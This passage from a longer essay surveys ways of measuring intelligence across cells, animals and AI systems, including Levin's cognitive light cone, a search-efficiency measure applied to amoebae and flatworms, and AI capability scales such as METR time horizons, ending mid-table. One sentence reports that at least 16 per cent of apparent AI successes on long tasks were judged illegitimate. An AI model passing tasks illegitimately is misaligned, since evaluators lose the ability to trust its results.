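Levin's other measure, the cognitive light cone, is the size in space and time of the largest goal that a system can pursue. The name comes from relativity, where an event's light cone contains everything that can affect it or that it can affect. The measure depends on the scale of the goal, not the range of the senses, so seeing a distant star does not enlarge anyone's cone. A bacterium follows the local concentration of sugar. A rat remembers and plans a little, but it cannot work towards an event two months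 away in the next town. People can try to stabilise food prices over the coming century. A group of cells can also have larger goals than its members. Each cell in a salamander's leg regulates only its own chemistry and immediate surroundings, but after an amputation the cells together rebuild a leg of the right size and then stop.

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, treat the light cone as having many dimensions, including reach in space, memory, anticipation, the complexity of goals and the variety of means for achieving them. A system can be high on one dimension and low on another. A honey bee, for example, can navigate over a fairly large area, but its cone may extend only a short way in time. The light cone is therefore a profile that only partially orders systems. It also leaves out skill, since a person who devotes a lifetime to world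 peace has a large cone even if they achieve nothing.

### The formula for saved search

*Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) measures skill by how much searching a system avoids. It starts from the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, who described problem-solving as a search through possible states. They thought the task of intelligence was to prevent an "exponential explosion of search". Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 combinations and thirty produce more than a billion.

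Chis-Ciure and Levin first describe a problem space with five parts. Their model of a crawling amoeba gives each part a concrete value.

| Part | Meaning | In the amoeba model |
|---|---|---|
| States (S) | The relevant configurations the system can be in, including its starting and goal states | About 500 patches of the cell's outer layer |
| Operators (O) | The elementary moves between states, each with a cost | Pushing out a temporary "foot" of about 3 µm, roughly every 15 seconds |
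| Constraints (C) | The moves that are physically impossible | A limit on tension, beyond which the cell cannot push outwards |
| Evaluation (E) | A number for how good or bad each state is for the system | The energy the cell spends per unit of distance |
| Horizon (H) | How many steps ahead the system typically looks | About one step, or a third of a second |

They then compare two costs. The blind cost, τ_blind, is the average total cost for a searcher that chooses at random among the permitted moves until it reaches a goal state. The system's own average cost is τ_agent. The search efficiency is

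K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent).

Random search is thus the null model, and it must have the same states, moves, constraints and costs as the system. A system that matches random search has a K of 0, and one that does worse has a negative K. A 200-fold saving gives a K of about 2.3, since log₁₀ 200 ≈ 2.3, and a sextillion-fold (10²¹) saving gives a K of 21.

K has a fixed zero, and changing the base of the logarithm only multiplies every value by a constant (one unit of K is about 3.32 bits). K is therefore formally a ratio scale for a given problem, but it has the same limits as Romero and colleagues' difficulty levels. A K of 4 means a 10,000-fold saving, which is 100 times the saving at a K of 2, not twice as much, and zero marks only random performance.

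If the savings from independent stages of a search multiply, their K values add. If a bag is lost in a hotel with ten floors and 20 rooms on each, someone who opens doors at random, and forgets which ones, needs 200 tries on average. Knowing the floor reduces this to 20 tries, for a K of 1. Also knowing the position along the corridor reduces it to one try, a further 20-fold saving that adds 1.3 to K. The total of 2.3 matches the overall 200-fold saving.

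The rule fails for many tasks done in successive steps. If the first leg of a journey takes 10 minutes instead of 100 and the second takes 1 minute instead of 100, their K values are 1 and 2. The whole journey takes 11 minutes instead of 200, so its K is about 1.3, not the sum of 3. Chis-Ciure and Levin state that savings must multiply for the rule to hold. They also hope to add K across levels of organisation, from cells up to whole organisms, but they would first have to show that savings multiply across those levels.

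### The amoeba

The first application is to *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba that crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP. Chis-Ciure and Levin consider a cell that has to travel ten cell lengths, or 100 µm, to reach a patch of nutrients. To estimate how long a blind search would take, they use a coefficient, D, for how quickly an unguided cell spreads out. They set D at 30 to 40 µm² per minute, based on the single-cell tracking in *Hypoxia triggers collective aerotactic migration in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Cochet-Escartin, Demircigil and colleagues, 2021). A randomly moving cell takes roughly L²/D to wander a distance L, so the blind search takes between 10,000/40 = 250 minutes and 10,000/30 = 333 minutes, or about 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the guided trip at about 100 seconds, citing earlier work. The guided trip is therefore 150 to 200 times faster, which gives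 a K between 2.18 and 2.30.

The figure of 100 seconds looks too short, since the cell would have to move at 60 µm per minute. In the experiments in *A Cytohesin Homolog in Dictyostelium Amoebae*, normal cells moved towards cyclic AMP at about 10 µm per minute, so the trip would take about ten minutes. Chis-Ciure and Levin's own description of the cell's moves, 3 µm every 15 seconds, gives a similar speed of 12 µm per minute. With a ten-minute trip, the saving is only 25- to 33-fold and K is about 1.4 to 1.5.

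The time a blind search would take is also uncertain. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that another common formula, L²/(2D), would halve this estimate and lower K by 0.3. But both formulas estimate how long a cell takes to move 100 µm from its starting point in any direction. Reaching a particular patch usually takes much longer, and in an unbounded space the average time is infinite. K therefore depends on the size of the dish, which the model does not specify.

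The number thus combines a measured rate of random movement with an assumed journey and a simplified formula. Nobody timed guided and unguided cells on the same task. The calculation does not use the 500 patches, the tension limit or the horizon. Chis-Ciure and Levin want K to express savings in physical work, such as energy, but here they use time. The time and energy measures agree only if guided and unguided cells spend energy at the same rate.

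### The flatworm

The second application uses an experiment that Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues published in 2019 in *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*. They kept the flatworm *Dugesia japonica* in a solution of barium chloride, which blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells. In Chis-Ciure and Levin's summary of the results, about 83 per cent of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had complete heads that tolerated barium. The tolerance disappeared after 30 days in fresh water, and a second exposure then destroyed the head within a day, so the adaptation was not a permanent genetic change. In the adapted heads, the levels of about 2,700 RNA transcripts, or 1.98 per cent of the known coding sequences, had changed.

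Levin finds this remarkable because flatworms never encounter barium in the wild, so evolution should not have given them a response to it. The worms' cells also turn over too slowly for resistant ones to outbreed the rest. Levin concludes that the cells must somehow find the right combination of genes to turn up or down from a huge number of possibilities.

Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate how long a blind search for the right combination would take:

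1. They suppose that tolerance requires a joint change in just ten of the 2,700 transcripts, which they treat as genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten.
2. They suppose that only the worm's stem cells can try new combinations. A worm fragment has about 100,000 of these, and each tries one combination per division cycle of 30 hours.
3. Working through every combination then takes 5.6 × 10²² cycles, or about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds.
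4. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds. The ratio is about 2 × 10²¹, so K is about 21.

Researchers measured the 37 days and the altered transcripts, but the blind search is a model. It uses the number ten, which does not come from an experiment, and changing only that number gives very different values of K.

| Genes that must change together | Possible combinations | Time for blind search | K |
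|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 million | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 billion | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |

If two genes were enough, blind search would do almost as well as the worm. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their null model very conservative because it ignores the great majority of the worm's genes and lets all the stem cells search in parallel. Both choices lower K, but the model also assumes that only one combination works, which raises it. If a million combinations worked, K would fall by 6.

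Newer data from Levin's laboratory affect the other main number, the 2,700. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, sequenced RNA from individual whole worms and found only 132 genes whose activity differed between barium-adapted and untreated worms. Of these, 42 had also changed in worms that had regrown from tail pieces without any barium, so they may have more to do with regrowth than with tolerance. The 2019 experiment had no such control. Choosing ten genes from 132 gives a K of about 8, and choosing ten from the remaining 90 gives about 6. The counts are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one used heads pooled from several worms and a different threshold for a change in activity. Still, K can move from 21 to 6 depending on how the genes are counted, so it is not a reliable lower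 bound on the worm's intelligence.

Kapsetaki and colleagues also looked for signs that individual worms had found different solutions. Ten of the twelve adapted worms had similar patterns of gene activity and two had another, although two worms are too few to establish a second type. These results count against the idea that each worm finds its own solution among many. They are equally consistent with a search that always reaches the same solution and with a ready-made response to disturbed potassium levels that barium happens to trigger. Kapsetaki and colleagues suggest that the response may be "intrinsically encoded". Sequencing kills the worm, so nobody has yet followed one animal's path to its solution. K would be 21 in either case, because the formula does not separate what a system works out from what it inherits. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills in order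 to make that separation.

### How much depends on the null model

A null model that finds the goal ten times faster lowers K by exactly 1, and one that is ten times slower raises it by 1. K is therefore robust to small errors, such as uncertainty about how fast amoebas wander, but not to choosing the wrong kind of null model.

In the flatworm model, blind search cannot build on partial success, because nine correct genes out of ten are worth no more than none. If each useful change instead helped a little by itself, a simple procedure could try genes one at a time and keep every change that helps. It would need at most 2,700 trials for each of the ten genes, and with 100,000 cells working in parallel and sharing their results, it would finish within ten division cycles, or about 12.5 days. Measured against this procedure, the worm's K is about −0.5. Whether the worm did something extraordinary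 therefore depends on whether the useful genes help separately or only together, which no experiment has shown.

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge part of the problem with an example from the brain. For a patch of cortex with 10,000 neurons and a million connections, a random walk could move through possible connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of spikes, and K would depend on which was chosen. They think it is a strength of the measure that researchers must state such choices openly.

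If two systems face the same problem, the effort of blind search cancels out, and the difference between their K values is just the logarithm of the ratio between their own search efforts. That comparison is sound, but it no longer needs a null model. If the problems differ, the difference in K depends mostly on the null model. The gap between 2.3 for the amoeba and 21 for the flatworm mainly reflects a decision to model one problem as a walk across a short distance and the other as a choice among 10²⁷ combinations, so it does not show that flatworm tissue is more intelligent than an amoeba.

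### Rolling balls and folding proteins

K can also be high for things that few people would call intelligent, such as a ball rolling down the inside of a bowl. If the bowl's surface is divided into a grid of 10,000 squares, a ball released at the rim crosses about 50 of them on its way to the bottom, whereas a random walk from square to square would take 10,000 steps or more. The random walk takes at least 200 times as many steps, so the ball's K is at least 2.3, about the same as the amoeba's.

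A protein, which folds from a chain of amino acids into a particular shape, scores well above the flatworm. If a chain has 100 links and each can take three positions, it has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible arrangements. Even at 10¹³ arrangements per second, a blind search would take about 5 × 10³⁴ seconds, so a protein that folds in one second has a K of about 35. Biochemists call this puzzle Levinthal's paradox. The usual answer is that forces within the chain favour partly folded stages on the way to the final shape, much as gravity draws the ball downhill.

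One possible reply is that the null model must obey the same constraints as the system. If gravity is one of the constraints, a "blind" ball also rolls downhill, and the real ball's K drops to 0. But the same reasoning applies to the amoeba, whose movement up a chemical gradient also follows from physics and chemistry. The formula doesn't specify which causes belong to the problem and which to the system's policy, so someone has to decide.

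Another possible reply uses the definition of intelligence that Chis-Ciure and Levin take from the psychologist William James, "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". They add that an intelligent system reaches its goal despite unforeseen obstacles. In a weak sense the ball meets this definition too, since it can start anywhere on the rim and reach the bottom by a different route each time. Many proteins, too, refold after heat unfolds them. Excluding such cases takes a stricter requirement, which could be based on an example from Levin. A dog that sees food on the other side of a fence has to move away from the food to go round. A ball in a similar position stays in the first dip it reaches. A protein is a harder case, because random thermal motion can carry it over small barriers.

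Living systems sometimes change their means. *The Principle of Dynamic Holism* (Sims, 2023) describes how the single-celled *Stentor roeselii* responds to a stream of irritating particles with a series of avoidance behaviours, each more effective than the last, until it detaches and swims away. The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported this in 1902, and other researchers replicated it in 2019. Pezzulo and Levin give an example from newts, in which eight to ten cells normally join to form the wall of a kidney tubule. When experimenters make the cells enormous, a single cell bends round on itself to form the same tube. Both cases fit James's definition much better than rolling downhill. But the formula for K has no term for obstacles or changes of method, and neither application tested them. A researcher could block a system's usual route and calculate K again. An animal that found a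 way round would keep much of its score, while a ball trapped behind a ridge would never reach the goal.

Levin would not object to the ball getting a small score. He calls simple self-regulating circuits such as thermostats the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity, and thinks a minimal kind of goal-directedness exists throughout physics. A protein outscoring a flatworm is a bigger problem for the measure, because it puts the two in the wrong order rather than just giving a small score to something expected to score zero.

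### The dispute over cognition in cells

Chis-Ciure and Levin present K as a way out of a long argument about whether cells think, and they reply to three sets of critics. The philosopher Fred Adams argues that biologists equivocate when they use words such as "learning", "memory" and "decision-making" for cells, because they loosen what the words mean. On his view, cognition proper requires internal representations that are about something, present it under a particular aspect, and can be wrong. The aspect matters because someone can want to meet the author of a novel without wanting to meet the woman next door, even if the two are the same person.

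The reply again uses flatworms. A drug can change the voltage pattern across a worm's body while leaving its anatomy normal, with one head. If experimenters then cut the worm, it regrows with two heads, and does so again after later cuts. Because the voltage pattern doesn't match the worm's current body, Chis-Ciure and Levin interpret it as a representation of the body the cells should build after an injury. They add that growing tissue can misread such patterns. They also argue that requiring every system to have the features of brains assumes from the start that brains set the standard.

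The experiment shows that a stored state guides later growth. But a thermostat set to 25 °C in a room at 18 °C also stores a value that differs from the current one, and Adams would hardly accept it as a thinker. The flatworm work does not show that tissue can represent one body plan under two different aspects. Chis-Ciure and Levin concede that K does not automatically measure cognition in Adams's sense, so even a high and well-founded K would not answer this objection.

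Carrie Figdor, also a philosopher, objects to assigning cognitive functions to organisms without regard to their evolutionary history. Biologists identify traits partly by descent. A bird's wing and a fly's wing are both used for flight, but they evolved separately and from different structures. Figdor thinks cognitive capacities also evolve together with the physical structures that carry them out, so "memory" in a flatworm's tissue need not be the same trait as memory in a human brain, even if they play similar roles.

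Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that calling a system cognitive is a claim about which tools work on it, and that the claim should be judged by the discoveries it leads to. They also say that their method respects biological detail, because researchers have to fill in the problem space with measured properties of a particular organism, such as the tension its membrane can bear. This second answer would be stronger if those properties had affected either value of K. A simpler defence is that comparing performance does not require a shared trait. A falcon can be faster than a cheetah although wings and legs have different evolutionary histories. Figdor's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that cells have memory in the same sense as people than against a comparison of search effort. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (2025) proposes investigating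 how particular capacities evolved instead of first trying to define what counts as cognitive.

The third objection concerns the evidence. The psychologist Ignacio Loy and colleagues reviewed experiments on associative learning, in which an organism links two stimuli, as Pavlov's dogs linked a bell with food. In the experiments on single-celled organisms, they found clear limitations and at least some failures to replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin largely accept this correction and welcome it. But they reply that such experiments are difficult, and that no clear boundary separates simple learning from cognition, because the same neural circuits can support both simple associations and rule learning.

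The experimental evidence is mixed. Most biologists came to believe that single cells can learn in simpler ways but cannot form associations. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, argue for reopening the question. They revisit Beatrice Gelber's neglected experiments on conditioning in *Paramecium aurelia* and suggest that the old criticisms can now be reinterpreted. In a related species, researchers paired a vibration with an electric shock until the cells avoided the vibration even without the shock. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* points out that the researchers did not rule out that the shocks had merely made the cells more responsive in general. Ruling this out would have required a control group that received the same shocks and vibrations at unrelated times.

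The abstract of *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* reports that *Amoeba proteus* cells learned a pattern of movement when experimenters paired an electric field with a peptide that attracts them, and that the learned movement lasted 44 minutes on average. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* lists further cases, including a slime mould that normally moves towards warmth but came to prefer cooler places after training with food. Sims cautions that cells in a laboratory often face stimuli they would never meet in their natural habitat, so the results may be weak evidence of how, or whether, the cells use the same abilities in the wild.

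This evidence doesn't affect either value of K, because neither model includes learning from experience. It matters more for James's definition, since a cell that learns can reach the same goal by new means when the old ones stop working.

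## Scales built from test results for people and AI systems

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses one set of test results to estimate both how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. It compares test-takers with one another, so it doesn't need an imagined baseline like the random searcher used to measure the search efficiency of a cell or a worm. Several scales for AI systems are now based on this method.

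### Fitting a scale to results

In the simplest version, the chance that a test-taker of ability θ passes a question of difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 per cent. The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The natural logarithm of the odds is ability minus difficulty.

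Suppose Ann and Ben each answer many easy and many hard questions.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% right (odds of 9) | 75% right (odds of 3) |
| Ben | 75% right (odds of 3) | 50% right (odds of 1) |

Ann's odds are three times Ben's on both kinds of question, so her ability is ln 3, or about 1.1 units, above his. Both have three times better odds on the easy questions than on the hard ones, so the hard ones are 1.1 units more difficult. If the hard questions are placed at 0, Ben is also at 0, Ann is at 1.1 and the easy questions are at −1.1. If Ben then gets 25 per cent of some very hard questions right, his odds are 1/3, so those questions must be at 1.1. The formula predicts that Ann, who has never seen them, will get half right. Real results are never this tidy, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most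 probable.

Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, so the scale has no true zero. A given difference always multiplies the odds by the same factor, which makes this look like an interval scale, but the spacing comes partly from the formula. Someone could instead give Ann an ability of 3 and Ben 1, put the three kinds of question at 1/3, 1 and 3, and calculate the odds as ability divided by difficulty. Every prediction would be the same, but Ann's ability would now be three times Ben's.

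Ann leads Ben by the same amount on easy and hard questions, so a tester can use either kind to compare them. This holds only while the same questions are hard for everyone taking the test. For people, multiplying two ten-digit numbers is harder than recognising a cat, but for a pocket calculator the multiplication is easier. If calculators were also tested, the fitted difficulties would depend on how many calculators were included, and a calculator's estimated ability would depend on how much of the test was multiplication. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object to fitted scales because of this dependence, since both the AI systems and the tests keep changing.

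### Scales for what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues set difficulty in advance by describing what a task requires. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand. Eleven cover cognitive capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover features that make a task harder without requiring more thought. Each rubric describes levels from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above", with three example questions per level.

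A language model then applies every rubric to every test question. Zhou and colleagues annotated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks this way and checked that the model's levels agreed with people's. In one well-known question, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to work out where Sally will look for it. This question might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

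One of the two extra features is volume. A system that gets 95 per cent of simple additions right will pass a question requiring ten correct additions only about 60 per cent of the time, although the arithmetic is no harder. The other feature is atypicality, which matters because a model may have memorised the answers to common questions. A separate rating records how easily someone could guess the answer, as in a multiple-choice question.

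Zhou and colleagues plot a model's success rate against the level of demand on each dimension. The model's ability on that dimension is roughly the level at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. The 18 abilities form a profile. In a simplified example with four dimensions, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is two levels too low. Comparing averages would suggest that the model should succeed, since its average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25.

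Zhou and colleagues found that, across 15 language models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering gained most in reasoning, learning and abstraction, and understanding other minds. The study also found that many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) did not measure quite what their designers intended. Some had too few questions at certain levels, and others required abilities they were not supposed to test.

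The best evidence for the scales is how well they predict success on individual questions. An average score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition, is little help with this because it is the same for the easiest question and the hardest. A statistical predictor that used the demand levels did better than predictors that used the questions' text, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks it had not been trained on. The levels therefore capture something about difficulty that also applies to new material. However, good predictions don't require equal steps between levels, so this doesn't show that going from level 1 to level 2 is as large an improvement as going from level 3 to level 4.

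### Common units for people and machines

The rubrics had a rule of thumb that about a tenth as many people should reach each level as reach the one below. Romero and colleagues tried to replace this rule with data by basing the levels on the share of the world's population that would succeed at a task.

Romero and colleagues collected published human results on text-only questions from five sources. PISA tests 15-year-olds in many countries, and TIMSS tests younger pupils in mathematics and science. ICAR is an open collection of reasoning tests, UK Biobank is a large health study of British adults, and ReliabilityBench is a set of tasks designed for language models. None of these samples represents the world's population. The researchers therefore gave a language model each question, the success rate in the sample and a description of who was in it, and asked the model to estimate the success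 rate for the whole world. They instructed it to allow for factors such as unequal schooling, what people forget after leaving school, and cognitive decline.

The model's estimate can change a question's level substantially. Suppose 40 per cent of the pupils in a sample answer a question correctly. With a base of 10, that share would put the question at level 0.4. If the model estimates that 20 per cent of the world would succeed, the level rises to 0.7, and if it estimates 10 per cent, the level rises to 1.

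The next step is to find the base of the logarithm for each rubric. If only a third as many people succeed at each level as at the level below, the base is 3 and one person in 81 succeeds at level 4. With a base of 10, one person in 10,000 does. Reaching the same level can therefore be much rarer on one dimension than on another. After converting the dimensions to common units, Romero and colleagues found that current AI models scored higher relative to people on knowledge than on the other dimensions.

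The researchers tested the method by having the model predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as one age group. With the best prompts, the errors were small and the questions mostly stayed in the right order. But the actual extrapolation is much larger, from schoolchildren and volunteers to everyone alive, including people who can't read the question. It can't be checked directly because nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population.

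The scale also has a ceiling. With a base of 10, a task that only one living person can do is at about level 9.9, and a task that nobody can do has no level because zero has no logarithm. The scale can show that an AI system has gone beyond every human, but it can't measure how far beyond.

### One score from many incomplete tests

AI benchmarks often become too easy within months or years, so an old model and a new one may have no useful test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by fitting a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score. Their formula is

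score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the difficulty of the benchmark's tasks varies. This is the formula from item response theory, applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single question. Models tested on both an older and a newer benchmark link the two, just as Ben's results on the very hard questions made it possible to predict Ann's. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they add little to the links between benchmarks.

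The data don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Ho and colleagues fixed both by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, is at 2.65, so the formula gives them about 83 and 93 per cent on WinoGrande. The ratio of these values has no meaning because it depends on where the zero is set. GPT-5's value is 1.7 times GPT-4's, but if the zero were a benchmark one unit harder, the values would be 0.60 and 1.65, and the ratio would be 2.75. The difference would still be 1.05. Ho and colleagues suggest using this difference as a unit, so that o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4.

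The single score predicts results fairly well, accounting on average for 71 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Some of its errors follow a pattern, which is relevant to whether one number is enough. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind most of this work, maintains a rescaled version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A top score ranks a model above other models but doesn't show which tasks it can do reliably.

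EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, based on Anthropic's own benchmark score. An acceleration of 1.9 times is meaningful only if a step high on the scale is the same size as a step lower down, so a scale that merely ranks systems in the right order is not enough. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps as Celsius does, because each one measures something related to capability but not identical to it. Even if Lewis is right, the score did accelerate, but the score alone cannot show whether capability did too.

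### Time horizons

METR's scale uses a familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) gives two reasons for this choice. The time experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, and AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each model on each task six times and fits a curve. In Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation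 and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the formula appears as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. This is item response theory again, with the logarithm of human time in place of a fitted difficulty. If α is 3 and β is 0.5 for some model, with time in minutes, its chance of success is 73 per cent on a 16-minute task, 50 per cent on a 64-minute task and 27 per cent on a 256-minute task. Its 50 per cent horizon is 64 minutes, but its 80 per cent horizon is only about 9 minutes.

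The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work by itself. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks that are as long as its 50 per cent horizon. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

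Time has a true zero, so the horizon looks like a ratio scale, and one kind of ratio claim is justified. If model A has a horizon of one hour and model B has a horizon of two, the tasks on which B succeeds half the time take skilled people twice as long as those on which A does. This doesn't mean B is twice as capable. Height is on a ratio scale too, but an athlete who clears a bar at 2 metres is not simply twice as good a jumper as one who clears 1 metre. Task lengths also can't be added up freely, since METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

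The same proportional increase in time horizon may not always represent the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people take to do it. Difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than the straight-line version on all twelve of their measures.

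The choice of scale affects whether progress looks linear or exponential. Ho and colleagues found that the capability scores of the best models rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year, while METR's horizons, which are measured in minutes, grew exponentially. These findings are compatible because the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the capability score. Each unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40, so a gain of 0.55 units multiplies it by 7.6.

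### How long the horizons are now

Measured in minutes, the growth has been very fast.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (update of November 2026) | About a work week |

The longest time horizons are the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. The interval is wide because METR's suite had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of them were guesses. In May 2026, METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

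METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The unit for the longest tasks is therefore now partly a judgement about how long people would take. The update also included tasks that depend on judgement. METR's staff thought none of the evaluations the models designed were good enough to use.

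Errors in the human completion times affect the time horizons much more than the trend. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent. The choice of tasks does affect the trend. When METR (2026) expanded its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

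The required success rate matters at least as much. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes a METR report estimating that the best public models of early 2026 could complete tasks about 12 hours long with 50 per cent success, but only tasks about an hour and a half long with 80 per cent success. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes illegitimate.

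A model's measured time horizon also depends on the test conditions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's 50 per cent horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when the model must answer without writing out its reasoning. That estimate used a different set of tasks, so the missing reasoning does not explain the whole gap between half an hour and a week.

Horizons are shorter still for ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate horizons at 80 per cent success. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam got the longer estimates by converting Epoch capability scores into horizons, so conversion errors may account for some of the gap. METR expects horizons to differ greatly between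 kinds of work, since its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Comparing two horizons therefore requires knowing the reliability level, tasks and conditions used for each.

### Whether animals and cells could be included

Item response theory requires only that different test-takers attempt some of the same tasks. Dogs, crows and toddlers could all try the same puzzle boxes and barriers, and a researcher could estimate each one's ability and each task's difficulty from the results. The model would probably fit poorly, because species differ so much in which tasks they find hard.

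The single capability score could include animals only if some test-takers did both the anim
tasks and the AI benchmarks. Crows have not taken language-model benchmarks, but people can do both those and the puzzle boxes given to crows. One score would still have to predict success at both, and a model that has never handled an object might do very well on the benchmarks but fail at the puzzle boxes.

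Time horizons and population levels depend on human performance, so they work poorly for tasks that people find impossible or very easy. Some nutcrackers find thousands of seeds that they hid months earlier. If no unaided person can do the same, the task has neither a human time nor a population level. Going round a fence to reach food is so easy for people that it sits close to zero on either scale, although it separates dogs from many simpler animals. Time horizons also require that the time people take on a task predicts whether the system being tested will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between the two for AI models on tasks that involve understanding video, and there is no reason to expect a stronger one for crows.

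Demand scales are the best candidate for extending to animals, because their rubrics describe the task rather than who passes it. Zhou and colleagues started from a list of capabilities that draws partly on research into animal minds, and they dropped some, such as auditory processing, only because they don't apply to text-based models. Researchers could restore these and add finer levels near zero, where most animal tasks would otherwise bunch together.

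An amoeba would need new rubrics, because following a chemical gradient makes almost no demand on any of the existing 18. A biologist could write a rubric that ranks switching to a new method of escape, as *Stentor* does, above following a gradient. The result would be an ordinal scale, but human success rates could not be used to measure the distance between its levels, because no person can take the test.

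## Whether one number can stand for many abilities

A single score for several abilities depends on the weight given to each. If systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything, the choice of weights makes little difference. If abilities vary independently, the weights can decide which of two systems ranks higher, and the test results do not determine the weights. This is the main objection to measuring intelligence with one number, and its strength depends on how closely abilities vary together in people, animals and AI systems.

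### How weights change a ranking

Suppose three systems take tests of language and navigation, each marked from 0 to 10. System A scores 9 for language and 2 for navigation, B scores 5 for both, and C scores 2 for language and 9 for navigation.

| Rule | A (9, 2) | B (5, 5) | C (2, 9) |
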